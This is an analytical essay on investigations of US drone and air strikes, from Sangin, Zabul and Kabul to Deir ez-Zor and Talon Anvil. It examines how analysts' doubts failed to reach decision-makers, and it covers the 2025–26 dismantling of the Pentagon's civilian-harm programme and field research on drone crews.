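On 6 April 2011 a platoon of US Marine reservists was searching for bombs along a road in the Upper Sangin Valley, in Helmand province. Besides the platoon itself, four sites took part in what followed. Marine officers at Patrol Base Alcatraz, 12 miles from the fighting, decided whether to strike. The Predator's pilot was in Nevada, the video analyst in Indiana, and the intelligence coordinator at a base in California with a trainee. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, which draws on the 381-page military investigation and on interviews, gives this sequence:

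- At 8:20 the platoon reports gunfire, and the officers at Alcatraz request air support.
- Seven minutes later the Predator is overhead. The officers press the platoon's lieutenant, Christopher Huff, for his men's positions. He says they are on the road or within 50 yards of it, but some are more than 200 yards away.
- At 8:41 the pilot reports muzzle flashes from three figures lying in a poppy field. Thirty-one seconds later Alcatraz tells him to prepare a strike if he can confirm that they are hostile.
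- At 8:49 Alcatraz authorises the strike.

The missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and a Navy medic, Benjamin Rast. They had been in the poppy field, firing west at buildings where they thought the Taliban were.

The analyst in Indiana had come close to working this out. He typed that three "friendlies" were in view, and then that they were shooting west. He withdrew the identification almost at once, writing "disregard", then "not friendlies", then "unable to discern who pers are" ("pers" means personnel). He remained certain that they were shooting west, which was the vital clue because attackers west of the road would have been firing east, towards the Marines on it.

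The analyst's chat messages went to California. The coordinator and the trainee thought that the shots were going east, so the trainee asked the analyst to check again and did not tell the pilot about the disagreement. The pilot knew how little time was left, but the analyst could not hear the radio traffic and did not know that a strike was minutes away.

Dividing the crew led to the relay through California and the analyst's lack of a radio. It did not cause the wrong positions, which would have misled a pilot in a jet just as badly, or a second mix-up, over a building. Alcatraz identified the target by a building's number on a map, and a corporal in the field realised seconds before impact that the building was behind his own men. The pilot's misreading is harder to classify. When he watched the recording afterwards, he saw the flashes pointing away from the road and could not understand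 how he had seen the opposite. A small black-and-white picture may have contributed, but so may the expectation of finding Taliban there, which a pilot overhead would also have.

A single-seat jet would have had no analyst. The distant network provided a second assessment that was right about the direction of fire, but failed to deliver it to anyone who could use it.

Marine Colonel Randy Newman, who led the investigation, put much of the blame on Huff, who had lost track of his men and could have called off the missile until the moment it was fired. Newman also criticised two sergeants for sending inaccurate positions. He attributed the deaths to "miscommunications" and found nobody "culpably negligent or derelict in their duties". Huff told investigators that the enemy fire had mostly died down and that he felt he had the situation under control, but his superiors, who were 12 miles away,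 were in more of a hurry.

### May an analyst interrupt a strike?

Shortly before the Sangin strike, the battalion in charge at Alcatraz had changed its procedures to get Predator strikes faster and prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from the Distributed Ground System, the analysts' network. Newman nevertheless concluded that the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder. The analysts replied that they had been trained not to intervene when US troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or evidence of a possible war crime. Neither exception covered doubts about whether the targets were Americans.

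The battalion's motive was reasonable. Marines under attack are supposed to get air or artillery support within ten minutes, and an analyst who raises every uncertainty could lead to deaths. In this case, the analyst's first message was partly wrong by his own account, and a pilot who received all five messages would have had to make sense of them during a firefight.

A rule could give analysts the right to be heard before a strike without giving them the right to stop it. It could oblige the coordinator to tell the pilot, in one sentence, whenever an analyst disagrees about who is shooting or in which direction. The ground commander would still make the decision. This would have added seconds at Sangin, where eight minutes passed between the pilot's report and the authorisation. At Uruzgan, where the analysts' warning came more than an hour and a half before the attack, the delay would have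 been negligible.

Analysts also need a suitable channel to make themselves heard. Khan (2011), in *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike*, reports that after an earlier strike the Air Force had begun installing equipment that let analysts talk directly to pilots, but that the Indiana base did not have it. A voice on the headset is probably harder to overlook than a chat message, though this needs experimental testing.

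The earlier strike was probably the one in Uruzgan, although Khan dates it to 2009. The error seems to come from the Los Angeles Times article on Sangin, which says that in February 2009 a drone crew mistook a civilian convoy for the enemy, despite analysts' warnings about children, and that the attack killed at least 15 people. *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), from the same newspaper, gives the same minimum death toll for a 2010 strike on a convoy and names McHale as the investigator. Khan mentions both a 2009 strike and the February 2010 one, so a reader could easily count one event twice.

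### Zabul: a bomber with its crew on board

The strike in Zabul province on 9 June 2014 began with much the same mistake as the one in Sangin. A Special Forces team and Afghan troops were waiting for helicopters at the end of a day's operation when someone fired on one of their positions, in a valley. The crew of the B-1B circling above had been told where the friendly troops were. At 19:51 they saw muzzle flashes at the valley position, pointing west, and correctly judged that they came from friendly troops. Then part of the group climbed a nearby ridge to get a better angle on the enemy. The move was announced over the team's radio, but the people arranging the strike did not share the information properly. When the crew saw flashes on the ridge at 19:54, they and the JTAC mistook the men there for the enemy.

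They did check for friendly troops, who carried infra-red strobes, lights that are invisible to the naked eye. The JTAC asked whether the crew could see any strobes on the ridge, and they could not. But U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) explains that the bomber's targeting camera could not detect such strobes. Neither the four crew members nor the JTAC knew this. The pilots' night-vision goggles could pick up strobes at up to 7,000 metres, but the bomber was flying a five-mile orbit more than 8,000 metres away.

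At 20:01 the JTAC gave the crew a plan that placed the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target. Their last reported position, still on the crew's screen, was about 150 metres to the southeast. Six minutes later someone on the aircraft asked the JTAC to confirm the 300 metres, received the same answer and did not pursue the matter. Three passes then failed because of problems with the weapons system and the radios. The bombs fell at about 20:21 (the investigators' summary gives 21:21, which does not fit their timeline).

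Communication failed among the people on the ground and in the air, and the decision involved no crew in Nevada, analyst in Indiana or chat room. The JTAC, on his first mission with this team, was more than a kilometre from the men on the ridge. One of their radios had a flat battery and another a broken switch, and the bomber's crew missed at least a dozen of the JTAC's calls. The investigators concluded that everyone involved had moved towards a "pre-determined action", and that repeated talk of "effective fire" had created a false sense of urgency. Those conclusions would largely fit the Uruzgan strike, which McHale investigated.

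After the Sangin strike, the coordinator said that "we simply ran out of time". In Zabul, where the bomber was delayed, 27 minutes passed between the flashes on the ridge and the explosions, but the extra time did not help because nobody used it to compare the target with the last known position of their own men.

Two of the errors at Sangin, the wrong friendly positions and the misread flashes, also occurred with a bomber crew overhead. The suppressed second opinion did not, because nobody outside the strike team was checking the bomber's video. This case shows that the two shared errors can happen without a remote pilot, though they might still be more frequent when the pilot is in Nevada.

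### Do drones cause fewer friendly-fire deaths?

In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) use the Sangin and Zabul strikes to defend remote crews. They were responding to a survey that found distrust of drones among JTACs, and Howard was a former JTAC. They count one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone killing or wounding US troops by mistake, against dozens for crewed aircraft. They suggest this is because drones can watch an area for longer and more people check each strike. They add that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft.

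According to Central Command figures that Gregory quotes, drones released 827 of the 14,674 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan from 2009 to 2011, or 5.6 per cent. If crewed aircraft caused 24 friendly-fire incidents, the smallest number that "dozens" allows, drones would have caused between one and two at the same rate per weapon released, assuming their share of weapons held throughout. They caused one, so on this measure drones look neither safer nor more dangerous than crewed aircraft.

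The comparison depends on the measure used. At one stage, drones made more than a quarter of the coalition's armed flights over Afghanistan, according to data that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism obtained and Airwars published. If incidents occurred in proportion to flights, about eight would have involved drones, so a single drone incident would be an excellent record. But few of those flights ended in a strike, and an aircraft that does not fire cannot hit its own side, although it can direct another's weapon.

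Democracy Now!'s *Air Force Increasingly Relying on Drones in Afghanistan* reports that by 2015 drones' share of the weapons released by the US Air Force in Afghanistan had risen to 56 per cent, but by then there were far fewer American soldiers on the ground to hit by mistake. A fair comparison would count only strikes close to friendly troops and would separate planned attacks from those made under fire, but none of these figures do so.

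Askonas and Howard write that at least four groups of people signed off on the Sangin strike. The analyst in Indiana, who did not sign off on anything, raised a doubt that was lost in the system. The case therefore fits poorly with the plausible suggestion that more checks make drone strikes safer.

Counting incidents by which aircraft fired also hides part of the drone's role. Helicopters carried out the Uruzgan strike, but the Predator crew's reports did much to bring it about. Gregory cites a study of military records from 2010 and 2011 which found drones ten times more likely than conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Askonas and Howard's count points the opposite way, but it covers harm to friendly troops, and drones could be worse at avoiding civilian casualties yet better at avoiding friendly ones.

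Investigations can establish the sequence of events in a strike, but not how often crews ignore or heed their analysts. McHale's interviews revealed that the analysts' warning about flanking stopped in Nevada, and that a lawyer in Kandahar had opposed the strike. But investigators study strikes that went wrong. If crews also ignored their analysts in hundreds of strikes that hit real insurgents, or listened to them and called off hundreds of attacks, those cases would not have led to a 2,000-page report like McHale's. Even the failures are an incomplete sample, because US commanders are not necessarily obliged to investigate accidental civilian deaths unless a war crime is suspected, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

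The investigators do not seem to have favoured their own services. McHale, an Army general, criticised an Air Force crew, but all the penalties that followed were for ground commanders and their staffs. Newman, a Marine, mainly blamed another Marine. The Air Force general who led the Zabul inquiry faulted the bomber's crew as well as the soldiers.

### What changed afterwards

After Uruzgan, McChrystal ordered harder training scenarios, standard terminology, a travelling team to train command posts, and new instruction in reporting civilian casualties. He also accepted McHale's recommendation to stop using "military-age male", because the term had come to imply hostility. Army guidance now warned that "flanking" could also imply hostility. According to Gregory, however, the journalist Nick Turse found that "military-age male" and the thinking behind it persisted in 2013.

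The Sangin strike is the closest thing to a test of these reforms, and the result is discouraging. Less than 14 months after the Uruzgan strike, an analyst's doubt again got no further than the intelligence coordinator. The new voice link had not reached the analyst's base, so the strike does not show whether the link works. It does show that the Air Force was slow to install a remedy it already had, while a Marine battalion was changing its rules in the opposite direction.

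Earlier efforts to reduce civilian deaths suggest that written orders do little by themselves. In 2007, 2008 and 2009, coalition commanders issued directives restricting air strikes, but strikes that killed many civilians followed each one. Gregory considers McChrystal's 2009 directive the most successful. A senior air commander of the time thought its text differed little from the earlier ones, and credited McChrystal's daily insistence that his officers account for what they had done. This is one officer's opinion, but it fits the delegation argument, since these officers answered to someone who cared about the civilians and could end their careers.

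*Miscommunication blamed for deadly U.S. mistake in Afghanistan* (Burns, 2014) reports that after Zabul, the Army said it was considering changes in tactics, and the Air Force said it would study the findings before deciding on discipline. The mistaken belief about strobes should be the easiest fault to correct. Investigators found it among other Air Force aviators, other JTACs and many ground units, and the relevant manuals did not mention the limitation. The manuals could be amended and an examination would show whether people had learned of the limitation, but it would be much harder to test for an eagerness to strike.

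## Investigations of strikes that missed higher aims or escaped oversight

The people who arranged the strikes in Uruzgan, Sangin and Zabul wanted to protect soldiers on the ground, but they got the target wrong. In the first armed strike that a drone crew flew from another continent, the crew hit the vehicle they were aiming at but spoiled an attack that two generals in the theatre were preparing.

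### Mullah Omar's escape, October 2001

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American air war in Afghanistan, a Predator followed a convoy from the Kandahar home of Mullah Mohammed Omar, the leader of the Taliban, to another group of buildings. Lieutenant General Chuck Wald and his deputy, Dave Deptula, watched the video in the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. They had F-16 fighters with 1,000-pound bombs two minutes away, and Deptula was 98 per cent sure that the man in the convoy was Omar. Then Wald heard an unknown voice on his radio say "You are cleared to fire". A missile destroyed a vehicle outside the building, and Omar and his staff ran out and escaped.

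Woods, in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, draws on interviews with both generals and on the memoir of their superior, General Tommy Franks. Authority over the Predator was divided as follows:

- Air Force operators flew it from the grounds of the CIA's headquarters in Virginia, where CIA analysts oversaw them.
- Wald's air operations centre was supposed to direct the whole air campaign, but its plan for the night did not include the Predator.
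- Franks led US Central Command, which is responsible for the region. According to his memoir, his command had the final say on who would fire.

Franks also wrote that "in combat there has to be one line of authority", and complained that his command, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA had all been involved.

Accounts of who gave the order conflict. According to an NPR report, Public Radio Tulsa's *The Rise Of The Drone, And The Thorny Questions That Have Followed*, the CIA took control and fired. In *Predator's Big Safari*, a history of how the Air Force armed the aircraft, Whittle (2011) writes that Franks ordered the shot. The earliest account is from The New Yorker, summarised a week after the event by Buncombe (2001) in *CIA 'had the opportunity, but not the authority'*. In that account, nobody at the CIA had the authority to fire, so the agency turned to Central Command. Franks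 saw a legal obstacle to bombing the building, and the crew received an order to hit the vehicles outside and film "who came out".

The last two versions are consistent with each other and with Franks's own account of his authority. If they are right, Franks, the theatre's senior commander, made a decision within his authority, and nobody told his air commander. That seems more likely than the CIA acting alone, but Deptula told Woods that he was still uncertain who had issued the order.

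Deptula calls the result a significant lost strategic opportunity. This assumes that Omar was in the building and that the bombs would have killed him, and it ignores anybody else inside. NPR reports that the smaller missile was chosen because of the risk to innocent people. According to Buncombe, Navy jets destroyed the building soon afterwards, so any objection to bombing it had been dropped by then, but the missile had already warned Omar. If the shot was meant to show who was inside, it worked, but nobody had planned what to do when they came out.

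The episode also made Wald so angry that he threatened to call off that night's bombing, the opening of the campaign.

Distance made the surprise possible, because a crew in Virginia could fire into Wald's battle without anyone in his headquarters knowing who they were. A crewed jet over Kandahar would probably have depended on his centre for fuel and airspace. Even so, Wald could see the Predator's video, and someone who knew the plan could have phoned him. The main problem was that few people had thought much about who was in charge of the drone, as Deptula admits. Time pressure mattered less, because the convoy had stopped and the fighters were waiting.

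Putting one organisation in charge would not have prevented every kind of mistake. Five days later, according to the memoirs of the CIA officer Gary Schroen, the CIA almost bombed one of its own teams with a drone because analysts had apparently mistaken the team for al-Qaeda.

### Deir ez-Zor and the ceasefire, September 2016

A ceasefire took effect in Syria on 12 September 2016, after months of negotiations between American and Russian diplomats. If it lasted a week, the two countries were to begin coordinating their air strikes on Islamic State and another jihadist group. On 17 September, American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft spent about an hour attacking what they thought was an Islamic State position near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor. The men there were probably Syrian government troops, whom Islamic State was besieging and Russia was supporting.

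Syria declared the ceasefire over two days later. Damascus and Moscow cited the strikes, while Washington put more of the blame on an attack on an aid convoy that same evening, so nobody can say how much the strikes alone contributed. The strikes also harmed the coalition's own war effort. In *US strikes on Syrian troops*, Porter quotes the Syria specialist Fabrice Balanche as saying that the Syrian army had held its mountain base there continuously since March and that the strikes let Islamic State take it.

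Brigadier General Richard Coe of the US Air Force led the investigation. His team interviewed more than 70 people and studied over 250 pages of written testimony, according to Pellerin in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*. Most of the findings are classified, but Coe briefed journalists and Central Command released a redacted summary.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*, surveillance aircraft started following a vehicle two days before the strike, and analysts wrongly labelled it as belonging to Islamic State. When it reached a camp where men without recognisable uniforms treated it "with deference", the analysts extended the label to the whole camp. CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) describes the aircraft overhead as remotely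 piloted, so drones supplied the pictures behind the error. British Reaper drones also fired in the attack, the British defence ministry told Airwars for *Coalition admits four key allies killed at least 15 Syrian troops* (2016).

Distant analysts also raised some of the doubts. One of them saw a tank in the video and typed into a chat room, "What we're looking at can't possibly be ISIL", another name for Islamic State. Air Force Times (2016) reports Coe's explanation that officers in the air operations centre had recently seen Islamic State take a tank from the Syrian army in the same area. The tank was therefore weak evidence, though the analyst was right that the force was not Islamic State. Porter, who read the redacted summary, adds that a regional station of the Distributed Common Ground System, the video analysts' network, raised concerns that never reached the air commander, Lieutenant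 General Jeff Harrigian, or his staff.

Much of this resembles Uruzgan and Sangin, where analysts' doubts also failed to reach the people making the decisions. But other warnings reached the air operations centre in Qatar and had no effect. Half an hour before the strike, a caller reported a possible flag at one of the targets, and nobody acknowledged the call. The investigators blamed "task saturation and target fixation", meaning that the staff were too busy and too intent on the target. The centre also had an intelligence agency's map that contradicted the one its officers were using to show who held the area, but the officers said they had not known about the agency's map.

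The summary criticises those officers for concentrating on what they could see in the video and neglecting what they already knew about the ground. Many hours of detailed drone video of a few dozen men drew attention away from the question of which army was defending that mountain. This is a different problem from a bad picture or a slow link.

Pilots in the theatre did no better. Crewed F-16s, A-10s and F/A-18s took part in the attack, and Coe said it would have continued if the Russians had not called.

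Authority was unclear even inside the headquarters. Air forces normally prepare for days or weeks before attacking fixed targets, a process they call deliberate targeting. They use a faster process, dynamic targeting, for targets that may soon move. The staff in Qatar began with deliberate targeting and switched to dynamic targeting. According to the summary, quoted by Airwars, it was "unclear who had the responsibility/authority to decide" between the two. Coe thought that mixing them had allowed the planners to avoid questioning their own conclusions.

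In its press release, CENTCOM partly excuses the misidentification by citing the "compressed timeline" of a dynamic strike. This is a poor excuse, because the officers created the time pressure themselves. By Porter's account, the summary found that the positions were obviously defensive and did not justify a change to the faster process. Tunnels and dug-in fighting positions could not move, and an extra day's checking that week would have helped American diplomacy a great deal.

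Porter thinks that the strike was deliberate. He notes that Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, opposed the planned cooperation with Russia, and that the coalition gave the Russians the wrong location in advance. Coe admitted that the Russians would have warned the coalition if they had known the correct one. Porter says that nobody explained how the error happened, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the operator described the target as nine kilometres south of the airfield instead of nine kilometres south of the city. The coalition would also have had little reason to announce the attack if it had meant to kill Syrian soldiers. Porter's criticism of the inquiry's independence is better supported, since Coe reported to Harrigian, the commander of the headquarters he was investigating.

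The coalition stopped as soon as it understood the Russian warning, but understanding it took 27 minutes. The Russians wanted to speak to their usual contact and would not give the message to the colonel who answered. Fifteen of the 37 strikes took place while they waited. Nobody was punished, because Coe found that everyone had acted in good faith.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, as American troops were withdrawing from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. A suicide bomber had attacked the airport days earlier, and President Biden had warned that another attack was likely.

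CNN's *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* (2021) describes how weak the evidence was. Ahmadi had a short conversation with people at what the military believed was a safe house of the local branch of Islamic State. Observers then followed his car for eight hours, saw him load water jugs and mistook them for explosives. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* adds that he picked up a laptop bag and drove a white Toyota Corolla, which matched intelligence about a planned attack but was also a common car in Kabul. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later said that the military had never found the Corolla it should have been tracking.

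The military decided on the strike, and commanders in the field could order it without asking their superiors. The CIA was also watching, and three people familiar with the events told CNN that it sent an urgent warning about civilians, possibly including children in the car. The warning came after the launch, seconds before the missile hit. CNN could not establish whether the military had told the intelligence agencies that it was about to fire.

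Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer and Pentagon official with no first-hand knowledge of the strike, said that if the military had asked the CIA to look for reasons not to fire, the CIA needed to be able to affect the launch. The same would be true if both teams were military. But CNN's sources were anonymous, and the CIA and the military were then competing over who would run future strikes in Afghanistan. A story in which only the CIA had seen the children was therefore useful to the CIA.

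Said found that "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" caused the mistake. He found no violation of the laws of war and recommended no criminal discipline. He proposed taking steps to reduce confirmation bias, improving communication and reviewing how the military checks for civilians before it fires. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that inquiries had made the same recommendations many times before. Coe had made similar ones. Nobody in Qatar had been assigned to argue against the identification, and Stars and Stripes reports that Coe recommended "red teams", groups of analysts who present decision-makers with an opposing view.

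General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, blamed "extreme time pressure". Zenko partly agrees, since people who expect a car bomb and have little time will take mental shortcuts. But eight hours is long enough for someone to ask what an innocent man's day would look like. Time was short only at the end, when Ahmadi drove home and his children ran out to the car.

Distance mattered here because nobody on the American side could walk up to the house, and this had little to do with where the crew sat. US troops at the airport, in the same city, knew no more about Ahmadi than a pilot in Nevada would have. Reporters who visited the house soon showed that the military's account was wrong.

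### A strike cell and the people who objected

The New York Times reported on 12 December 2021 that Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell, had repeatedly evaded the rules for protecting civilians in Syria (summarised in Stars and Stripes, 2021). A strike cell is a small operations centre that finds targets and directs aircraft and drones against them. Talon Anvil sometimes had fewer than 20 members, worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, and launched thousands of bombs and missiles.

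According to the Times, whose sources were mostly anonymous, many of the objections came from people outside the cell who worked with it. Air Force intelligence teams argued with its members over a secure telephone line, and pilots sometimes refused to bomb doubtful targets in crowded areas. The sources also said the cell had begun turning drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact, which left no video of the result.

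Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force JTAC who had directed strikes himself, rejects much of this in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He makes three main points:

- Every strike cell worked under a senior commander, who approved each strike or delegated that power to a subordinate. Delegation is normal when soldiers' lives depend on speed.
- Self-defence rules can apply a long way from any fighting. Enemy gun trucks closing in on friendly troops are a threat while they are still miles away.
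- A military review of strikes from 2015 to 2017 found that delegating authority "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties".

His second point is right about the law, but it also shows why the rule is easy to stretch. The Times reported that the cell described nearly every strike as self-defence, which removed the slower checks. The people who wanted to hit a car miles from the front also judged whether it was a threat. The review he cites covered far more than one unit, so a cell of 20 people could have behaved badly without changing its overall finding.

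If the Times is right, the same few people in the cell could choose a target, decide that it was urgent and direct the aircraft. The objectors could see what was happening but could not correct it, as the delegation account of oversight would predict. Some were far away and others were flying overhead, so distance did not determine who noticed a problem. But distance may have made the intelligence teams easier to ignore, since they could reach the cell only by telephone.

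The strikes at Deir ez-Zor and Kabul also took place under procedures for urgent attacks. In all three cases, calling the strike urgent reduced how much it was checked. Real urgency justifies less checking, as when a platoon is under fire, but observers had followed the vehicle at Deir ez-Zor for at least a day and Ahmadi for eight hours.

The Times had earlier reported on a strike at Baghuz on 18 March 2019, which it later linked to the same cell. Its reporters wrote that the bombs killed about 70 people, many of them women and children, that a military lawyer had flagged a possible war crime, and that officers concealed what had happened. Arab News reports that a later Army investigation rejected the charge of concealment. A crewed jet dropped the bombs. Analysts in Qatar were watching a drone's video when they fell, according to the Times, and asked one another in a chat room who had dropped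 them, much the same question Wald and Deptula had asked in 2001.

### Are remote strikes easier to review?

Distance may make oversight easier. A drone can film a place for many hours before it fires. People at several sites watch the same video, and their chat messages about it leave a written record. After a strike by a single-seat jet, investigators may have only a few minutes of camera footage and the pilot's memory. Deptula had good reason to resent the first drone strike, but he told NPR that the United States was using these weapons "under the most excruciating scrutiny".

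Several investigations support him. The Uruzgan transcript exists because the crew's conversations were recorded, and the Sangin pilot saw his mistake when he watched the recording. At Deir ez-Zor the analyst's typed warning survived, although the key people had all overlooked it. A doubt spoken in a noisy room would probably have left no record. Coe's team could not visit the site, and used the aircraft's video to confirm at least 15 deaths.

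The same figure shows the limits of overhead video, which cannot capture bodies in a tunnel or survivors' accounts of who is missing. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, which monitors the war, put the toll at 80 or more, and Coe himself believed the real number was well above 15.

Video also shows more about the target than about the decision to strike it. Wald and Deptula watched the missile hit in 2001 but did not know who had ordered it. Investigators also need the radio calls, chat and logs, which exist for crewed strikes too. The inquiry into the B-1B strike in Zabul had enough of these records to reconstruct the strike almost minute by minute. Drones therefore seem to have an advantage in how long they film and how many people are watching, but less of one in what investigators can learn about the orders.

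The Kabul strike is the hardest case for the argument. The military had the video from the start, but its leaders called the strike "righteous" and said that a large second explosion proved there had been a bomb in the car, although a propane tank behind the car was the more likely cause. Reviewing the video did not correct their mistake, because they watched it with the same expectations as before. Zenko said that the military changed its account only because independent investigators had investigated more thoroughly than it had. The Pentagon released the footage in January 2022, after the Times had sued for it, so outsiders could check the video only after the main facts were public.

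Secrecy can eliminate the advantage of having recordings and extra watchers. Zenko estimated that there had been 350 to 400 strikes in Pakistan with no documentary evidence available to the public. If Talon Anvil's members did turn the cameras away, they knew that a recording could be used as evidence. Extra watchers make abuse harder to hide only when they can report it to someone outside the unit who has the staff and power to investigate.

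### The review bodies in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, after the reporting on Kabul and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan with more than 100 actions for reducing civilian harm over four years. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by a member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, describes the main parts. Teams at the regional commands would map where civilians lived, challenge the assumptions behind planned strikes and assess reports of deaths afterwards, with support from a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work.

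The plan covered both crewed and uncrewed strikes, but some of its remedies closely fit the failures at Deir ez-Zor and Kabul. The teams included the red teams Coe had wanted, whose job was to question first impressions before they led to an attack.

The second Trump administration dismantled most of the programme. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that after February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes to it. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre (Army Times, 2026), and in June *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) described the Army's plan to close it. Congress did not repeal the law, so the centre still exists. It once had nearly 40 staff, and Just Security reports that seven remain. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought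 in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

The DoW Office of Inspector General examined the results in its *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (13 May 2026). "DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Just Security quotes the evaluation's finding that the department "did not fully implement any" of the plan's objectives by its deadline of September 2025. The steering committee had stopped meeting, and the regional commands had given up most of their specialists. The inspector general also said the department needed a plan for complying with the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that it already complied because it had a responsible official and the centre still had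 full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law requires the official and the centre to carry out particular tasks.

The Intercept (2026) quotes Bryant, a former chief of harm assessments at the centre, who called even this report a "whitewash". He had defended strike cells in 2022, which suggests he does not object to air strikes in general and gives his criticism more weight than an advocacy group's.

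The effect on oversight is clearest at Central Command, where the civilian-harm team shrank from about ten people to one, Just Security reports, while American forces carried out thousands of strikes in Iran. The commander, Admiral Bradley Cooper, told a senator that his staff had not examined public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals. Five days later he told another committee that he and his team had assessed those reports over the weekend and had linked only one strike, on a school in Minab, to American weapons. By comparison, Coe's team had interviewed more than 70 people about a single attack.

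It is harder to show that the cuts have caused deaths. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. But some of these officials had helped to build the programme, and American forces were also fighting in more places than before. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. With fewer people to assess reports, official counts are likely to become less complete, so a lower count in future would not show that strikes had become more careful.

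Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that the reaction to civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the programme (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). There was little sign of this in September, when the United States sent nobody to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a group it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). Colby had told the inspector general that the department would finish reviewing its civilian-harm policy by the end of December 2026.

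## Fieldwork, accident reports and Ukraine's remote control rooms

Investigators visit a drone squadron after something has gone badly wrong, so their findings are a poor guide to its routine work. Two doctoral researchers have studied that work among US Air Force drone crews. One was an anthropologist who had trouble getting access, and the other was a fighter pilot already in the service.

### How crews find out what they are looking at

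*24/7* (Elish, 2018) draws on fourteen months of fieldwork at six places in the United States between 2010 and 2015. Elish interviewed serving and retired officers, contractors and engineers, went to trade fairs and attended robotics classes at MIT. A proposed research partnership with the Air Force fell through after months of discussion, and defence department rules on research with military staff left her with less access to bases than some journalists had. She never saw a live mission and could not watch crews train. To protect her sources, she disguised the bases and used composite characters. Her study is therefore better evidence of how the Air Force divides the work, and how officers feel about it, than of what a crew does minute by minute.

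Citing a 2014 study, she counts 210 people for one round-the-clock patrol, with 61 near the area of operations and 149 in the United States. They include 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators and 56 intelligence analysts. Her interviewees said that civilian contractors often flew the take-offs and landings and nearly always did the maintenance at forward bases. A pilot in Nevada may therefore hand the aircraft to a contractor outside the military chain of command.

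The work can also separate crews from their colleagues. A squadron commander whom Elish calls Colonel Weston told her that staggered shifts had ended his unit's social life and that morale was very low. His pilots compared their job to "making the donuts", after an old advertisement in which a weary baker gets up every morning to do the same thing. Weston missed the fighter squadron that the drones had replaced, so nostalgia may have influenced his account.

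Cullen, the fighter pilot, got much closer to the crews. In his 2011 MIT thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, he set out to describe what operators know during a mission and how they learn it. *Predatory networks*, a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, lists Cullen's interviewees as 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts. Cullen also watched crews train at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. Long passages are blacked out in the public version of the thesis. Cullen also wanted to show that drone crews take an active part in war, so he was making a case on behalf of colleagues.

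His interviewees described the essence of a mission as "building a picture of what was going on". They could not do this with the camera alone. Even on scripted training flights, Reaper crews regularly asked what something on the screen was. They found out by talking to ground commanders and their staffs, intelligence analysts, and the officers directing operations. Each knew something different, and the crew had to decide whom to believe.

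Crews turned people they had never met into regular acquaintances. Elish explains that the ground control station's designers had not provided for two-way conversations with other teams, so crews improvised them. One commander, whose name the censors removed, set up voice and text links with troops in Afghanistan and built relationships with particular officers there. According to Geographical Imaginations, Air Force commanders also travelled to Iraq and Afghanistan to get to know the units they supported. Advocates of local command wanted roughly the same familiarity from crews who live with their unit, but remote crews had to work much harder to build it.

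The history of the Predator gives reason to doubt that distance is the main obstacle. In the 1990s its crews worked from Albania and Hungary, close to the Balkan wars, and knew very little about their missions. A headquarters in Italy sent a planning team, in a tent outside the control station, a list of 50 to 300 things to photograph. The team spoke to the crew through the tent flaps or by telephone because the experimental station could not handle secret information. Cullen calls these crews "a passive source of data". In 2002 and 2003, officers returning from work with the CIA persuaded the Air Force to concentrate the flying in Nevada, where crews would have better access to secure networks and intelligence than at a bare airfield in Kuwait or Pakistan.

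Those Predator crews were better informed after they moved thousands of kilometres away. The move alone does not explain the improvement, since the Air Force also armed the Predator, brought an intelligence coordinator into the control station and connected the crew to chat rooms. But the early crews show that people near a war can know very little about a commander's purpose when they are poorly connected to the operation.

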